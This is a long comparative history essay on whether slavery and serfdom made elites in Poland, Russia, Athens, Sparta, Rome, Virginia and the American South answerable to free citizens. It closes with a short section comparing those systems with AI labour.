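Russian nobles also controlled serfs but did not win a parliament, partly because they had originally received their land from the tsar and relied on his officials to catch runaways. The tsar also had his own unfree workers, the state peasants, who paid dues directly to the government. Russian nobles murdered Peter III in 1762 and Paul I in 1801, but they had no lasting institution to restrain the next tsar.

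The comparison suggests that unfree labour's effect on a ruler depends on who controls the workers and whether they can act for themselves. Polish nobles used serfs to become less dependent on the king. The tsar kept enough control over land, peasants and the means of coercion to remain stronger than his nobles. In Egypt, slave soldiers took the ruler's place by force. Unfree labour did not by itself make a ruler safe from his elite, and it gave commoners no more say in any of these countries.

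The Polish nobles' power also weakened the state. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything passed in that session, so Poland struggled to pay for an army. In 1791 reformers adopted a constitution that removed this veto and made the throne hereditary, but Kokkonen and Sundell note that Poland's neighbours conquered it before the new succession law could take effect.

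The last attempt to save the country led to a bargain with the serfs. In 1794 Tadeusz Kościuszko, who led an uprising against Russia, needed more soldiers than the nobles could provide. That May he promised peasants personal freedom and cut the labour they owed their lords, weeks after peasants armed with scythes helped him win a battle at Racławice. Many nobles ignored his orders, and Russia and Prussia crushed the uprising by the end of the year.

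## Did slavery weaken or strengthen free citizens in Athens, Sparta and Rome?

Polish nobles lived off serfs, restrained their king and gave commoners no say. Athens was one of the largest slaveholding cities in Greece, but its poor male citizens held more power than those in almost any other state before modern times. They voted on war and peace, sat on juries, and could fine, exile or execute the rich men who led them. Yet under the consent claim, rich Athenians with slaves should have had little need to please their poorer neighbours.

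### Finley on freedom and slavery

The historian Finley blamed slow technical progress on the attitudes of the rich. He also argued that wealthy Athenians turned to slaves because they could no longer exploit citizens. Elster, writing in the London Review of Books, sums up much of Finley's work with Finley's own phrase, "the advance, hand in hand, of freedom and slavery".

Finley's account starts with a crisis around 600 BC, when poor farmers were falling into debt and creditors could force a debtor to work for them or sell him. In 594 BC Solon, whom the Athenians had chosen to settle the conflict, cancelled debts and banned loans secured on the borrower's person. In a poem, he boasts of bringing home Athenians who had become slaves abroad.

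After Solon, rich Athenian landowners could not force citizens to work for them. They still needed more workers than their families could supply, and they had markets for their oil and wine, so they bought foreign slaves. Finley thought slavery grew where such landowners could find no workers in their own society.

In this account, the citizens gained power first and slavery followed, so the consent claim has the order backwards. Slavery may then have protected the citizens' gains, since landowners with slaves had less reason to push their neighbours back into bondage. The historian Edmund Morgan later made a similar argument about colonial Virginia.

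The rich may have accepted Solon's reforms because they needed soldiers. Scheidel (2005), in *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, points to neighbouring Megara, whose new popular government made creditors repay interest to debtors. Megara then defeated Athens at sea and kept the island of Salamis. Scheidel suggests that Solon, who later fought to win the island back, may have wanted a stronger army as well as social peace. This fits the bargaining theory, but much of the evidence comes from the biographer Plutarch, writing some seven hundred years later.

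### Slaves in Homer and Hesiod

The classicist Edward Harris challenged Finley's account in 2012, as Rihll had in 1996. Harris finds large-scale slavery already in the poems of Homer and Hesiod, which most scholars date to around 700 BC, a century before Solon. David Lewis developed the argument in a 2018 book. Vlassopoulos writes in *Recent books on ancient slavery, II* that rich men in Homer's poems use large groups of slaves to work in their houses and fields and tend their herds, and that the only other dependent workers are hired men.

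Owners could sell these slaves, give them away or kill them with impunity (Clements 2024). Odysseus has fifty slave women in his house, and his swineherd Eumaeus, himself a slave, has bought a slave of his own. Hesiod, who wrote for farmers, advises a man setting up a farm to get a house, an ox and a slave woman.

The idea that Athens once relied on native bondsmen comes mainly from Aristotle and Plutarch, who lived centuries later. Van Wees (2021) argues in *Slaving Practices in the Early Greek World* that debt bondage emerged only in the late seventh century BC, when the elite had long owned foreign slaves. If so, foreigners did not replace an older class of native workers.

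This is strong evidence against Finley's claim that slave societies first arose in Solon's time, but weaker evidence about Athens. Neither poet came from there, and a poem about heroes cannot show what share of the harvest slaves brought in. Vlassopoulos accepts that the slave trade grew greatly after Homer and that ownership may have spread beyond the elite. Athenian landowners around 600 BC may therefore have used both foreign slaves and indebted citizens, then bought more slaves when Solon protected the citizens.

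That version of Finley's argument may be right, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the link between Solon and the growth of slavery "interesting, but beyond proof". Historians also dispute what Solon banned. Lewis (2011), in *Greek Slavery in a Near Eastern Context*, refers to Solon's "alleged" ban on debt bondage. Harris thinks Solon stopped creditors from enslaving debtors outright but still let creditors make debtors work off their debts.

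Even if the Athenian elite already owned many slaves in 594 BC, it still had to make large concessions to poor citizens, so the early date of slavery does not support the consent claim.

### The silver mines and the fleet

A century later, slave labour helped to give poor Athenians more power. The state owned the silver mines at Laurion, south-east of the city, and took a share of their output. Most of the evidence about the miners comes from later decades, when nearly all of them were slaves. In about 483 BC, miners struck a rich vein. Herodotus, the fifth-century historian, writes that the Athenians planned to share out the money at ten drachmas a man, until the politician Themistocles persuaded them to build warships instead, for a war against the nearby island of Aegina.

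Themistocles' plan made poor citizens necessary in a way that a cash payment would not have done. The main Greek warship, the trireme, had a crew of about 200, most of them rowers. Athens had about 50 ships in 490 BC and built another 100 in 482. The full fleet needed

150 × 200 = 30,000 men

Athens had perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens, but only about 9,000 served as hoplites, infantrymen who bought their own armour. Most of the rowers therefore had to come from poorer families or outside the citizen body. The fleet helped defeat a Persian invasion at Salamis in 480 BC.

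Poor citizens gained power over the following decades. In 462 BC reformers took most of the powers of the Areopagus, a council of former high officials, and gave them to the citizens' council, assembly and courts. Athens began to pay jurors soon afterwards. By Scheidel's figures, about 20,000 citizens received some form of state pay by 440 BC. An anonymous Athenian writer who disliked democracy conceded that it was fair for the poor to have more than the rich, because the poor rowed the ships.

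The clearest evidence that the rowers mattered comes from 411 BC, when a group of rich men abolished the democracy. The crews of the main fleet, based on the island of Samos, rejected the new government and went on fighting Sparta on their own. Athens could not hold its empire without them. After the crews won two naval battles, the Athenians restored the democracy in 410.

But the fleet did not create popular government on its own. In 508 BC, 25 years before the silver strike, Cleisthenes had reorganised citizens into new local units that chose council members and supplied soldiers. Foreigners and slaves also rowed in the fleet. In 406 BC, when it was desperate for crews, Athens promised slaves their freedom if they rowed at the battle of Arginusae. It needed them for the same reason it had needed poor citizens, and it had to offer them something in return.

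The silver strengthened citizens partly because the assembly decided how to spend it. A king with the same mines could have hired foreign guards.

### How far did Athenian democracy rest on slaves?

One argument is that slaves did the work, which left citizens free to attend meetings. According to Observatorio Económico's *La economía de la esclavitud grecorromana*, an unskilled slave in classical Athens cost about 150 days of an unskilled worker's wages. An ordinary man who worked 300 days a year and saved a tenth of his pay could therefore buy one after five years. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks small farmers bought a slave when they could afford to, but calls the idea that small farms used slaves widely "pure fancy". Finley put slaves at about 30 percent of the population, and the mines, domestic service and family workshops could account for most of them.

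Politics also took less time than this argument implies. The assembly met about forty times a year in the fourth century BC, and Elster reports that 15 to 20 percent of citizens normally attended, so the average citizen went to six to eight meetings a year. Jury service took much longer, but the state paid jurors, and a poor man needed that pay more than he needed a slave.

Slavery probably mattered more through the incomes of the rich. Xenophon, writing in the fourth century, reports that the general Nicias had owned 1,000 slaves and hired them out to a mine operator for one obol each a day, free of costs. There were six obols in a drachma and 6,000 drachmas in a talent, so over 360 days he earned:

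1,000 × 360 ÷ 6 = 60,000 drachmas, or 10 talents

That income would have paid the crews of ten triremes for a month, at a drachma a day per man. Rich Athenians had to pay for warships and festivals, so part of it reached other citizens.

Nicias owned slaves but still needed his fellow citizens' approval. He stood for election and spent heavily on public shows. In 413 BC, while commanding a failing expedition against Syracuse in Sicily, he refused to retreat, and the Syracusans later killed him. According to the historian Thucydides, he refused partly because he expected the Athenians to condemn him to death when he got home.

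In *Reflections on helotic slavery and freedom*, Patterson treats slavery as one of several conditions for Athenian freedom. Slaves worked in vineyards, workshops and mines, which relieved small farmers of the elite's demands. But the farmers had first come close to revolt over debt, and ambitious aristocrats had offered them political rights instead of the land they wanted. Patterson also argues that even the poorest free man gained honour from not being a slave, and so had a reason to support slavery.

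Elster draws a harsher conclusion from Finley's work, that Greek democracy depended on slavery at home and an empire abroad. Finley never said this himself and rejected an older theory linking slavery and democracy. The Athenian empire, which collected money from subject cities, was not essential to democracy. Sparta destroyed the empire in 404 BC, and democracy survived for most of the next eighty years. By Scheidel's account, pay for attending the assembly rose six- to ninefold in the fourth century, while the state taxed the rich heavily to fund its navy.

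Athenian democracy survived a sharp fall in the number of slaves. After Sparta built a fort in Athenian territory in 413 BC, more than 20,000 slaves escaped, by Thucydides' count, and silver mining largely stopped for years. Oligarchs seized power in 411 and 404, but both coups followed military disasters and neither regime lasted much more than a year. Athens never went without slaves altogether, so no event shows whether its democracy needed them.

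### Sparta's fear of the helots

Spartan citizens trained for war while helots farmed their estates. Herodotus reports that 5,000 Spartans brought 35,000 helots to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. Helots spoke the same language as the Spartans, and most lived in their own communities. Athenian slaves, by contrast, came from many countries, and Finley noted that owners avoided having too many from one place.

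The Spartans were openly afraid of the helots. Cartledge (2024), in *Sparta*, writes that each new board of ephors, the five officials citizens elected every year, formally declared war on the helots. A Spartan could then kill a helot without religious guilt. Sparta's alliance with Athens in 421 BC included a clause about what to do if the slaves revolted.

This fear gave citizens a strong reason to stay united and restrain their leaders. Sparta had two kings, but the ephors could put either on trial. Male citizens ate together in messes, wore similar clothes and called themselves "the equals". Patterson groups Sparta with the American South and apartheid South Africa as *Herrenvolk* democracies, which give rights to a master people and humiliate everyone else.

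Even among Spartan citizens, a few men held most of the power. The assembly voted by shouting, and ordinary members seldom debated. A council of two kings and 28 men over sixty, who served for life, prepared the assembly's business and could block its decisions. A man who could no longer contribute his share of the mess meals lost his full citizenship. Herodotus put the number of Spartan men at about 8,000 in 480 BC, and Aristotle thought it had fallen below 1,000 by the fourth century. Around 399 BC, a conspirator called Cinadon had a recruit count the citizens in the marketplace, and there were about forty among some 4,000 other people.

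As citizens became scarcer, Sparta freed some helots to fight, which fits the bargaining theory. But freed men had no way to enforce a promise. Thucydides reports that the Spartans once invited helots to claim freedom for their service in war, chose about 2,000 and secretly killed them, because they thought the boldest would be the most likely to revolt.

Fear of revolt did not unite every elite. According to van Wees's *Conquerors and Serfs*, people between slavery and freedom did much of the farm work in many parts of Greece. Aristotle wrote that the *penestai*, the serfs of Thessaly in northern Greece, often rebelled. Yet the few noble families that dominated Thessaly fought each other for control. Spartan unity must also have had other sources, such as constant military training or the hostile neighbours who, as Vlassopoulos notes, were willing to stir up the helots.

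### Slaves and small farmers in Rome

Roman commoners also gained political rights through military service. According to Roman tradition, several times between 494 and 287 BC they refused to fight or stay in the city until the nobles gave way. They won their own officials, called tribunes, who could block other officials' acts, and eventually a law that made their assembly's decisions binding on everyone.

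In the traditional account, slavery later weakened the commoners. The Roman army conscripted men who owned at least some property, and most of them were small farmers. In the second century BC, wars overseas kept them away for years, so their farms fell into neglect and debt. Rich men who had profited from the same wars bought or seized the land and used captives as slaves to farm it.

In a passage in the Ancient History Sourcebook, the second-century AD Greek historian Appian explains that landowners preferred slaves because the army could draft free workers. Plutarch, in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus*, adds that the displaced poor became unwilling to serve in the army or raise children. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus passed a law to give public land to poor citizens, and a group of senators and their supporters then beat him to death.

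Nathan Rosenstein disputes much of this in *Rome at War*. By the late fourth century BC, Roman armies were already staying in the field through the autumn sowing, yet there is no sign that small farms were failing then. Men became liable for service at 17 but usually married at around 30, so most recruits were sons whom a small farm could spare. Archaeologists have also not found the general decline in small farms that the traditional account implies.

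| | Traditional account | Rosenstein's account |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of conscription on farms | Too few workers, then neglect and debt | Usually one less mouth to feed |
| Free rural population, 200–150 BC | Falling | Growing by 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year |
| Why citizens were short of land | Rich men replaced them with slaves | Sons divided farms that were already small |

At those rates, the population would grow by 57 to 111 percent over fifty years. Two sons who inherited a 10-acre farm would get 5 acres each, and by the middle of the century Rome had almost stopped founding colonies where they could get more land.

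Rosenstein also estimates that 34 to 40 percent of soldiers died in service. A reviewer of *Rome at War* (2004) corrected an error in the calculation and got 37 to 44 percent. Rapid population growth is surprising when so many young men were dying. Rosenstein argues that most of the dead were unmarried, and that their deaths left more room for those who stayed at home.

Campbell, in a review of Rosenstein's *Rome at War*, doubts that a mother and daughter could keep a farm that a rich neighbour wanted. He also finds it hard to see how Roman leaders, who struggled to find recruits, could have been so wrong in believing that the population was shrinking. Rosenstein replies that many men dodged the census to avoid unprofitable wars. The census figures rose overall between about 203 and 125 BC, but they do not settle whether the freeborn population grew, because Romans who freed their slaves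 usually made them citizens. Brunt thought this explained most of the increase.

The demographic criticism weakens the claim that slaves drove farmers off the land, but slavery could still have harmed those farmers' sons. Without slaves, large landowners would have had to compete for the growing number of landless men as tenants or labourers.

Roman commoners kept some hold on the elite as slaves arrived. Slaves took over some of the farm work, but Rome still needed citizens to fight. Tribunes briefly imprisoned consuls, the highest officials, during disputes over conscription in 151 and 138 BC. Laws of 139, 137 and 131 BC introduced secret ballots for elections, most trials and legislation, which made it harder for patrons to control how poor men voted.

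Scheidel dates the main loss of bargaining power much earlier. Political concessions for soldiers largely stopped after about 300 BC, before the greatest influx of slaves. By then Rome was giving citizenship to communities across Italy, and eventually as many as three-quarters of its citizens lived far from the city. They could serve in the army but seldom came to vote, so the nobles had less need to bargain with citizens in the capital. If Scheidel is right, extending citizenship to distant communities weakened Roman voters more than slavery did.

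### Slaveholding without popular government

The island of Aegina was reputed to own exceptional numbers of slaves. It also had up to 70 warships, which would have needed about 14,000 men, but it was probably an oligarchy. Corinth, which sent more ships against Persia than any Greek city except Athens, was fairly oligarchic too. Slaves and a large navy seem to have helped poor Athenians, but they did not bring democracy to either of these cities. Scheidel suggests that sea power depended more on money and a dense population than on the form of government.

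Mass military service did not reliably produce popular government elsewhere either. Scheidel used a survey of city-state cultures around the world to identify 16 that probably relied at some point on ordinary people to fight. Seven were monarchies, six had mixed constitutions and three were oligarchic republics.

Slavery was also important under kings. Lewis argues that Babylonia and parts of the Persian Empire used slaves much more than Finley believed. Patterson gives the example of Korea, where slaves made up an estimated 30 percent of the population early in the Yi dynasty, which began in 1392. Finley suggested the same share for Athens, but a king and an aristocracy of officials ruled Korea. Some poor Korean commoners became the slaves of powerful landlords because slaves did not have to work for the state or serve in its army.

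## Did slaveholding elites in the Americas answer to free citizens?

In Virginia, as in Athens, slavery and popular government grew together. At the first census in 1790, Virginia held 40 percent of the slaves in the United States. Virginian slaveholders, including Washington, Jefferson and Madison, led the new republic. Morgan (1972) argued in *Slavery and Freedom* that slavery made planters more willing to share power with white men. This is nearly the opposite of what the consent claim predicts, which is that planters with so many slaves would ignore their poorer white neighbours.

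### Morgan on Virginia

In the mid-seventeenth century most of Virginia's tobacco workers were indentured servants, poor English people who worked for a planter for several years in return for their passage. Before 1640, few lived long enough to cause trouble for the planters. Morgan estimates that at least 15,000 immigrants arrived between 1625 and 1640, while the population grew by less than 7,000. After 1640 fewer servants died, and the survivors wanted farms when their terms ended. Speculators had already claimed much of the good land, and by 1676 about a quarter of Virginia's freemen had no land.

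Planters at first responded with harsher laws. The assembly made young servants who came without a contract work until 24 instead of 21, and in 1670 it restricted voting to landholders and householders. A servant who killed a hog owed a year's work to its owner and another to the informer, and the owner was often the informer. One master gained six extra years of service from a servant who had killed three hogs worth about thirty shillings in all.

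But the freedmen had guns, because the colony needed armed men to defend it against Indian and Dutch attacks. Governor William Berkeley complained that at least six in seven of his people were "Poore Endebted Discontented and Armed". In 1676 freedmen joined Bacon's Rebellion, the largest popular uprising in the colonies before the American Revolution, and plundered the property of the rich.

Over the next decades planters switched to African slaves, who made up about half the labour force by 1700. Once workers lived longer, a slave for life was a better investment than a servant for a few years. Morgan does not think planters planned the political result. Fewer servants meant fewer landless freedmen, and those who remained could more easily get a farm. The assembly limited the punishment of white servants but excused masters who accidentally beat a slave to death. Between 1680 and 1720 the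 governor's council of great landowners lost power to the elected House of Burgesses, whose members paid more attention to small farmers.

Morgan's account differs from the bargaining theory, in which rulers make concessions to people they need. In his account, Virginia's planters made concessions when they needed poor white men less, because they had less to lose by sharing power. A planter whose workers can vote may have to raise wages or give up land. If slaves do the work, he can give his white neighbours a say in government without losing his labour force.

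Carp, in *The “Paradox” Paradox*, names several historians who have revised Morgan's account of Virginia. One of them, John Coombs, argues that the richest planters were buying many slaves well before the rebellion of 1676. This does little to weaken Morgan's account, because he did not claim that the rebellion caused the shift to slavery. A more serious problem is that elected assemblies also gained power in colonies with few slaves, such as Pennsylvania, so Virginia's assembly might have done so without slavery.

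### Did poor whites gain?

Theodore Allen disputed the argument in *Slavery, Racism, and Democracy* (1978), a review of Morgan's later book. Morgan had written that Virginia eventually had "too few free poor to matter". According to Allen, half of Virginia's white workers were bound servants in 1676 and another eighth were freemen without property. A century later the two groups together still made up more than 40 percent. Allen also cites the historian Jackson Turner Main's finding that white labourers were worse off in Virginia than in New England.

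Allen thought poor whites received a privileged rank instead of prosperity. In the Caribbean, where white labourers were scarce, planters let some people of African descent into the middle class and relied on them to help control the slaves. Virginia had too many landless whites to make them all property owners, so planters secured their loyalty by ranking every white person above every Black one. Planters had reason to fear an alliance between poor whites and Africans, because near the end of Bacon's Rebellion eighty Africans and twenty English rebels together refused to give up their weapons.

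By Allen's own figures, poor whites gained something, since the share without property or freedom fell from about 62 percent to a little over 40. But those who stayed landless gained little political power. Virginia kept a property qualification for voting until 1851, long after most northern states had dropped theirs. Morgan's argument therefore fits small landowners best, while Allen better explains why men without land or votes still defended slavery.

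### Extra seats for slaveholders

Under the three-fifths clause of the United States Constitution, a state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves, who could not vote. Virginia had 454,963 free people and 292,717 slaves in 1790, so it counted as having

454,963 + 0.6 × 292,717 ≈ 630,600 people

Virginia got 19 House seats under the three-fifths clause, at one seat for every 33,000 people counted. Its free population alone would have given it 13. Massachusetts, which then included Maine, had more free people but only 14 seats. The clause also gave slave states more electoral votes. Several historians have calculated that Jefferson, who won in 1800 by 73 votes to 65, would have lost without those extra votes.

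The three-fifths clause made slaveholders less accountable to northern voters. It did not by itself weaken poor southern whites, who shared in their state's extra congressional seats, but weighted state legislatures did. Jensen, Pardelli and Timmons (2023), in *Representation and Taxation in the American South, 1820–1910*, found that seven of fourteen southern states gave slave districts extra seats in both chambers. Some of these states counted slaves in full or at three-fifths, some gave more seats to districts that paid more tax, and others fixed the number of seats regardless of population.

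Suppose two counties each have 10,000 white people, and one also has 20,000 slaves. The county with slaves gets three times as many seats if the state counts everyone, and 2.2 times as many under the three-fifths rule. No more than about 40 percent of white men owned a slave in any southern state, so this weighting could give a minority of voters a majority of legislators. Slaveholders could then use their extra seats to block reform. None of the seven states switched to counting only white people before the Civil War.

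Small farmers sometimes won a fairer share of seats, but had to make concessions to slaveholders in return. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2022), the historian Robin Einhorn describes a deal in which slaveholders accepted reapportionment only if the legislature could not tax slaves at a higher rate than land and livestock.

### Mail and petitions

In 1835, northern abolitionists mailed thousands of antislavery pamphlets to the South. A crowd in Charleston, South Carolina, took them from the post office and burned them. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, let southern postmasters hold back such mail, and many continued to do so after Congress forbade it in 1836.

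Southern states also punished people who circulated antislavery writing. Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, argued in *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857) that slavery kept white men without slaves poor. In 1860 a North Carolina court convicted Daniel Worth, a minister, of distributing the book. This censorship is some of the best evidence for the consent claim inside the South, because slaveholders did not have to answer an argument that their poorer neighbours could not legally read.

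Slaveholders had less control over northerners. In 1836 the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 to set aside all petitions about slavery without discussing them. Southern members held only about 100 of the 242 seats, so this "gag rule" needed northern votes, which came mostly from Democrats who wanted to keep their southern allies. John Quincy Adams, a former president who sat in the House, attacked the rule for years, and many northern voters came to see it as a threat to their own rights. In 1844, when northern members could no longer support the rule without political risk, the House repealed it by 108 votes to 80.

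### Voting and schools across the Americas

In *Factor Endowments, Inequality, and Paths of Development Among New World Economies* (2002), the economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff extend the argument to the whole hemisphere, beginning with soil and climate. Sugar grew best on large plantations with many slaves, so places such as Barbados and Brazil soon had a few very rich families and a mass of people with nothing. Grain grew just as well on small farms, so the northern colonies of North America were more equal. Engerman and Sokoloff argue that elites in the unequal societies then restricted voting, schooling and access to land, which kept those societies unequal long after slavery ended.

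They point to two colonies that English Puritans founded at about the same time. In Massachusetts the settlers became known for hard work. On Providence Island, off Nicaragua, they soon left manual labour to Native Americans, slaves and servants. Literacy rates also fit the argument. About 80 percent of people in the United States could read and write in 1870, compared with about 16 percent in Brazil in 1872.

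Narrow elites also formed by means other than slavery. In Mexico and Peru, Spain gave a few families land and a claim on native labour, much of it forced. Argentina had relatively few slaves, but its governments gave huge tracts of land to favoured families and soldiers.

Voting in Brazil also changed in a way the theory does not predict. In the early 1870s, when slaves were still about 15 percent of the population, roughly a million men could vote, many of them poor and illiterate. An 1881 law introduced a literacy test and strict proof of income, which cut the electorate to about 150,000, and slavery ended seven years later. The earlier electorate was less powerful than its size suggests, because landlords often told their dependants how to vote. Even so, Brazil's elite allowed wide voting while slavery was secure and restricted it as slavery declined, which broadly fits Morgan's argument.

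Jamaica's planters went further, giving up their own say in government rather than risk sharing it with a Black majority. Slavery ended there in 1838, and freed people could vote if they had enough property, but fewer than 2,000 of about 440,000 Jamaicans voted in 1864. After a rebellion at Morant Bay in 1865, the planters' assembly abolished itself and handed power to a governor appointed by London.

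Nunn (2007), in *Slavery, Inequality, and Economic Development in the Americas*, an early version of a chapter he published in 2008, tested whether inequality explains why places that once had many slaves are poorer today. He compared 29 countries by the share of their people who were slaves in 1750 and their income per person in 2000. The link is weak in the raw data but strong once he allows for the colonising power and for population density in 1750. Slaves made up 90 percent of Jamaica's population in 1750 and 46 percent of that of the Bahamas. Nunn's main estimate is −2.63, which implies that with the Bahamas' share Jamaica's income would have been

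$3,640 × e^(2.63 × 0.44) ≈ $11,580

Much of that effect comes from how the United States and Canada differ from the other countries. Without those two, the estimate shrinks to −1.43, which would put Jamaica's income at about $6,800, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Nunn found little evidence that slavery lowered later incomes by increasing inequality. Within the United States, places with more slaves in 1860 had more unequal farm sizes, but that inequality did not predict lower income in 2000 or explain the link between slavery and income. Small slaveholdings also seem to have done at least as much harm as large plantations, although his Caribbean evidence for this covers only about a dozen countries.

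This is a problem for Engerman and Sokoloff's explanation, but less so for the consent claim. Nunn measured how unequally farmers held land, and political power could be far more unequal. A county of mid-sized farms was still subject to the laws of a state that planters controlled.

### When planters taxed themselves

Southern planters mostly did not push taxes onto the poor, though we might expect them to have done so if they could ignore other white people. Property taxes, which fell mainly on land and slaves, supplied about 74 percent of state tax revenue in the period Jensen and colleagues studied. By one estimate they cite, the richest third of citizens paid at least two-thirds of all taxes before the Civil War.

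Jensen and colleagues argue that planters accepted such taxes when they wanted something the state could provide more cheaply than they could, alone controlled the government, and expected to keep control. A planter who might lose power had reason to fear an efficient tax office, because his opponents could later use it against him. Einhorn, in *American Taxation, American Slavery*, similarly argues that slaveholders feared strong democratic government as a threat to slavery.

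In the 1840s planters began to want railways. Cotton prices more than doubled between the middle of that decade and the late 1850s, but much good land lay too far from a navigable river. Jensen and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how taxes responded in states with weighted legislatures and states without them. They estimate an extra response of 2.06 dollars per white resident for each unit rise in the logarithm of the cotton price. For a doubling of the price, that is

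2.06 × ln 2 ≈ 1.43 dollars a year

Poll taxes, a fixed sum per man that fell hardest on the poor, did not rise faster in the weighted states. The extra money went mainly to railways, and schools gained little.

| Average in 1860 | Weighted legislatures | Unweighted legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| State railway spending per white resident, up to 1860 | $30.60 | $5.90 |
| White children aged 5 to 14 attending school | 56% | 63% |
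| State spending on public schools per white child | $0.72 | $0.89 |

With only seven states in each group, a few unusual cases can strongly affect the comparison. Tennessee had an unweighted legislature, yet it spent $20.90 per white resident on railways, more than Georgia or Louisiana. But the weighting mostly dated from colonial times, before railways existed, so planters did not adopt it to get them. The gap in track had also largely closed by 1880, after Reconstruction had changed every legislature in the former Confederacy.

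These results qualify Wright's argument that slave owners cared little about railways. Some did care, but would not pay for them through a government that small farmers might one day control. The results also show that taxes on the rich are a poor measure of accountability, because southern planters paid more tax where they answered to fewer people.

Planters still had to be careful with poor whites. Jensen and colleagues suggest that a heavy tax on small farmers would have cost a lot to collect and might have provoked a revolt or driven people away. About a quarter of the white people born in the older slave states had left those states by 1860. Like the merchants in Bates and Lien's model, small farmers had some bargaining power because they could move.

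### What the Confederacy offered its soldiers

When eleven slave states went to war in 1861, planters needed white commoners more than ever, because they dared not arm their slaves. Slaves grew the food, which let an unusually large share of white men, perhaps three in four of military age, join the army. If the consent claim is right, white commoners should have gained most during the war.

At first the Confederacy relied on compulsion. In April 1862 it introduced the first national conscription in American history, for white men aged 18 to 35. That October it exempted one white man on each plantation with at least twenty slaves. Rich men could also hire substitutes. The 1863 tax law took a tenth of farmers' crops but left land and slaves untaxed.

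The Confederate and state governments made concessions after women rioted for bread in Richmond and other towns and soldiers deserted to feed their families. Congress stopped men from hiring substitutes to avoid the draft and, in 1864, taxed land and slaves at 5 percent. Planters who claimed the draft exemption now had to supply meat to the government and sell their surplus food at fixed prices. North Carolina, Georgia and other states spent millions of dollars on food for soldiers' families.

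White commoners had some power over slaveholders, and it grew when they could withhold military service. They won relief and fairer burdens but did not gain a larger share of government. Most white men could already vote, the Confederate constitution kept the three-fifths clause, and the legislatures that favoured slave districts did not change. Slaveholders had to answer to free white men about the costs of the Civil War, but hardly at all about whether to keep slavery.

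### What Black southerners won

The Confederacy turned to slaves as soldiers only in its last weeks. The Georgia politician Howell Cobb had warned that "if slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong". In March 1865 the Confederate Congress allowed the army to enlist slaves but did not promise them freedom. The War Department then required that each recruit have his owner's consent and be set free, much as Athens had freed its slave rowers before Arginusae. Only a few companies formed before the surrender.

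The Union had recruited nearly 180,000 Black soldiers by then, most of them from slave states. In 1864 Abraham Lincoln privately suggested that Louisiana give the vote to some Black men, especially "those who have fought gallantly in our ranks". This is the bargain Stasavage describes, votes in return for military service, but Lincoln, who proposed it, was the slaveholders' enemy.

From 1867, federal troops registered Black men to vote in ten southern states. In five of them, including South Carolina and Mississippi, the Republican Party controlled the whole state government for several elections in a row. Jensen and colleagues estimate that property taxes in these five states rose by about $0.80 to $1.24 more per white resident than in southern states outside Reconstruction, and that school spending rose too. In the other five, where planters' allies kept part of the government, taxes did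 not clearly rise more than in the states outside Reconstruction.

Taxes also rose locally. Pavithra Suryanarayan and Steven White found in *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (2020) that taxes per person during Reconstruction were higher in counties where slavery had been more extensive. World Policy Conference's *Political and socioeconomic effects of Reconstruction in the American South* links higher local property tax rates to Republican majorities and Black officeholders, though the effect was smaller in cotton plantation areas.

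The pattern reversed after the troops left. Taxes fell, and local administration weakened where slavery had been widespread. Suryanarayan and White found that, within the former slave counties, these changes were largest where inequality among whites was greatest. They infer that rich whites won over poor ones by defending the rank that Allen described, then weakened the offices that could have taxed the rich. Poor whites may also have wanted lower taxes for themselves, since small farmers paid property tax too.

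This is consistent with the finding that planters sometimes taxed themselves. Planters had weakened the tax system while Black men could still vote. From 1889 eleven southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black men, and some poor whites, from voting, and planters then paid more tax. Within ten years of these laws, property taxes had risen by about $0.55 per white resident, or a third. The new money went to universities more than to ordinary schools.

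Enslaved people had no legal means of holding slaveholders to account, and the means that freed people gained worked only while the federal government enforced them. Some of their gains outlasted federal enforcement. In counties with a larger federal presence during Reconstruction, Black people were more likely to own homes and farms nearly 25 years after it ended. Southern states also kept the public school systems that Reconstruction governments had built, although they spent far less on Black children than on white ones.

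## Does the argument about innovation apply to an economy run on AI labour?

Where unfree labour held back innovation, it did so largely because the workers were people. Slaves and serfs could hide how fast they worked, had little money to spend, and in some places cost so little that a machine would not pay for itself. AI labour, meaning work that AI systems do in place of human workers, differs on most of these points.

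| | Slave | Serf | Free worker | AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an extra worker | Interest on the price, plus upkeep | Little, since most serfs feed themselves | The wage | Chips and electricity to run another copy |
| Resale or redeployment | The owner can sell or move the slave | The lord can sell a serf apart from the land only in some places | The worker decides when to leave | The owner can switch the chips to other work or rent them out |
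| Effort withheld | Often, to avoid a higher quota | Often, where the lord can raise dues | Sometimes, on piece rates | No rest to protect, but the work may only look right |
| Ability to invent | Like anyone's, but with little reward | Like anyone's, with a reward only where dues are fixed | Like anyone's, with higher pay or a patent as reward | Growing fast, and strongest where a computer can check the answer |
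| Spending as a consumer | Almost none | Little | Most of the wage | None, since the income goes to the owner |
| Who owns it | The slaveholder | The lord, through the land | Nobody | The companies that own the model and the chips |

A planter who wanted another field hand had to buy someone whom other people had fed through childhood, while a company can add an AI worker by running another copy of a model it already has. The total capacity of the available chips limits how many copies can run.

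### AI as the machine

In the earlier example, a lord rejected a machine that cost 100 a year because the serfs it would replace cost him only 40 each. AI labour corresponds to the machine. An employer who uses it has already adopted a labour-saving technology, so cheap AI labour cannot discourage machines in the way that cheap serfs did.

Cheap human labour could still discourage automation in an economy run on AI. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do any work if it has enough computing power. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and literature. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands, so AI eventually does every type of it, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work stays with people because so many can do it that their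 wages are too low to justify using scarce computing power instead. Lords kept serfs for a similar reason, because their labour was cheaper than replacing it.

Restrepo expects the loss to be small because growth does not depend on supplementary work. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that a lot of what people now do for a living "may never be automated". But this result comes from a model of a kind of economy that nobody has yet observed.

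### AI that does research

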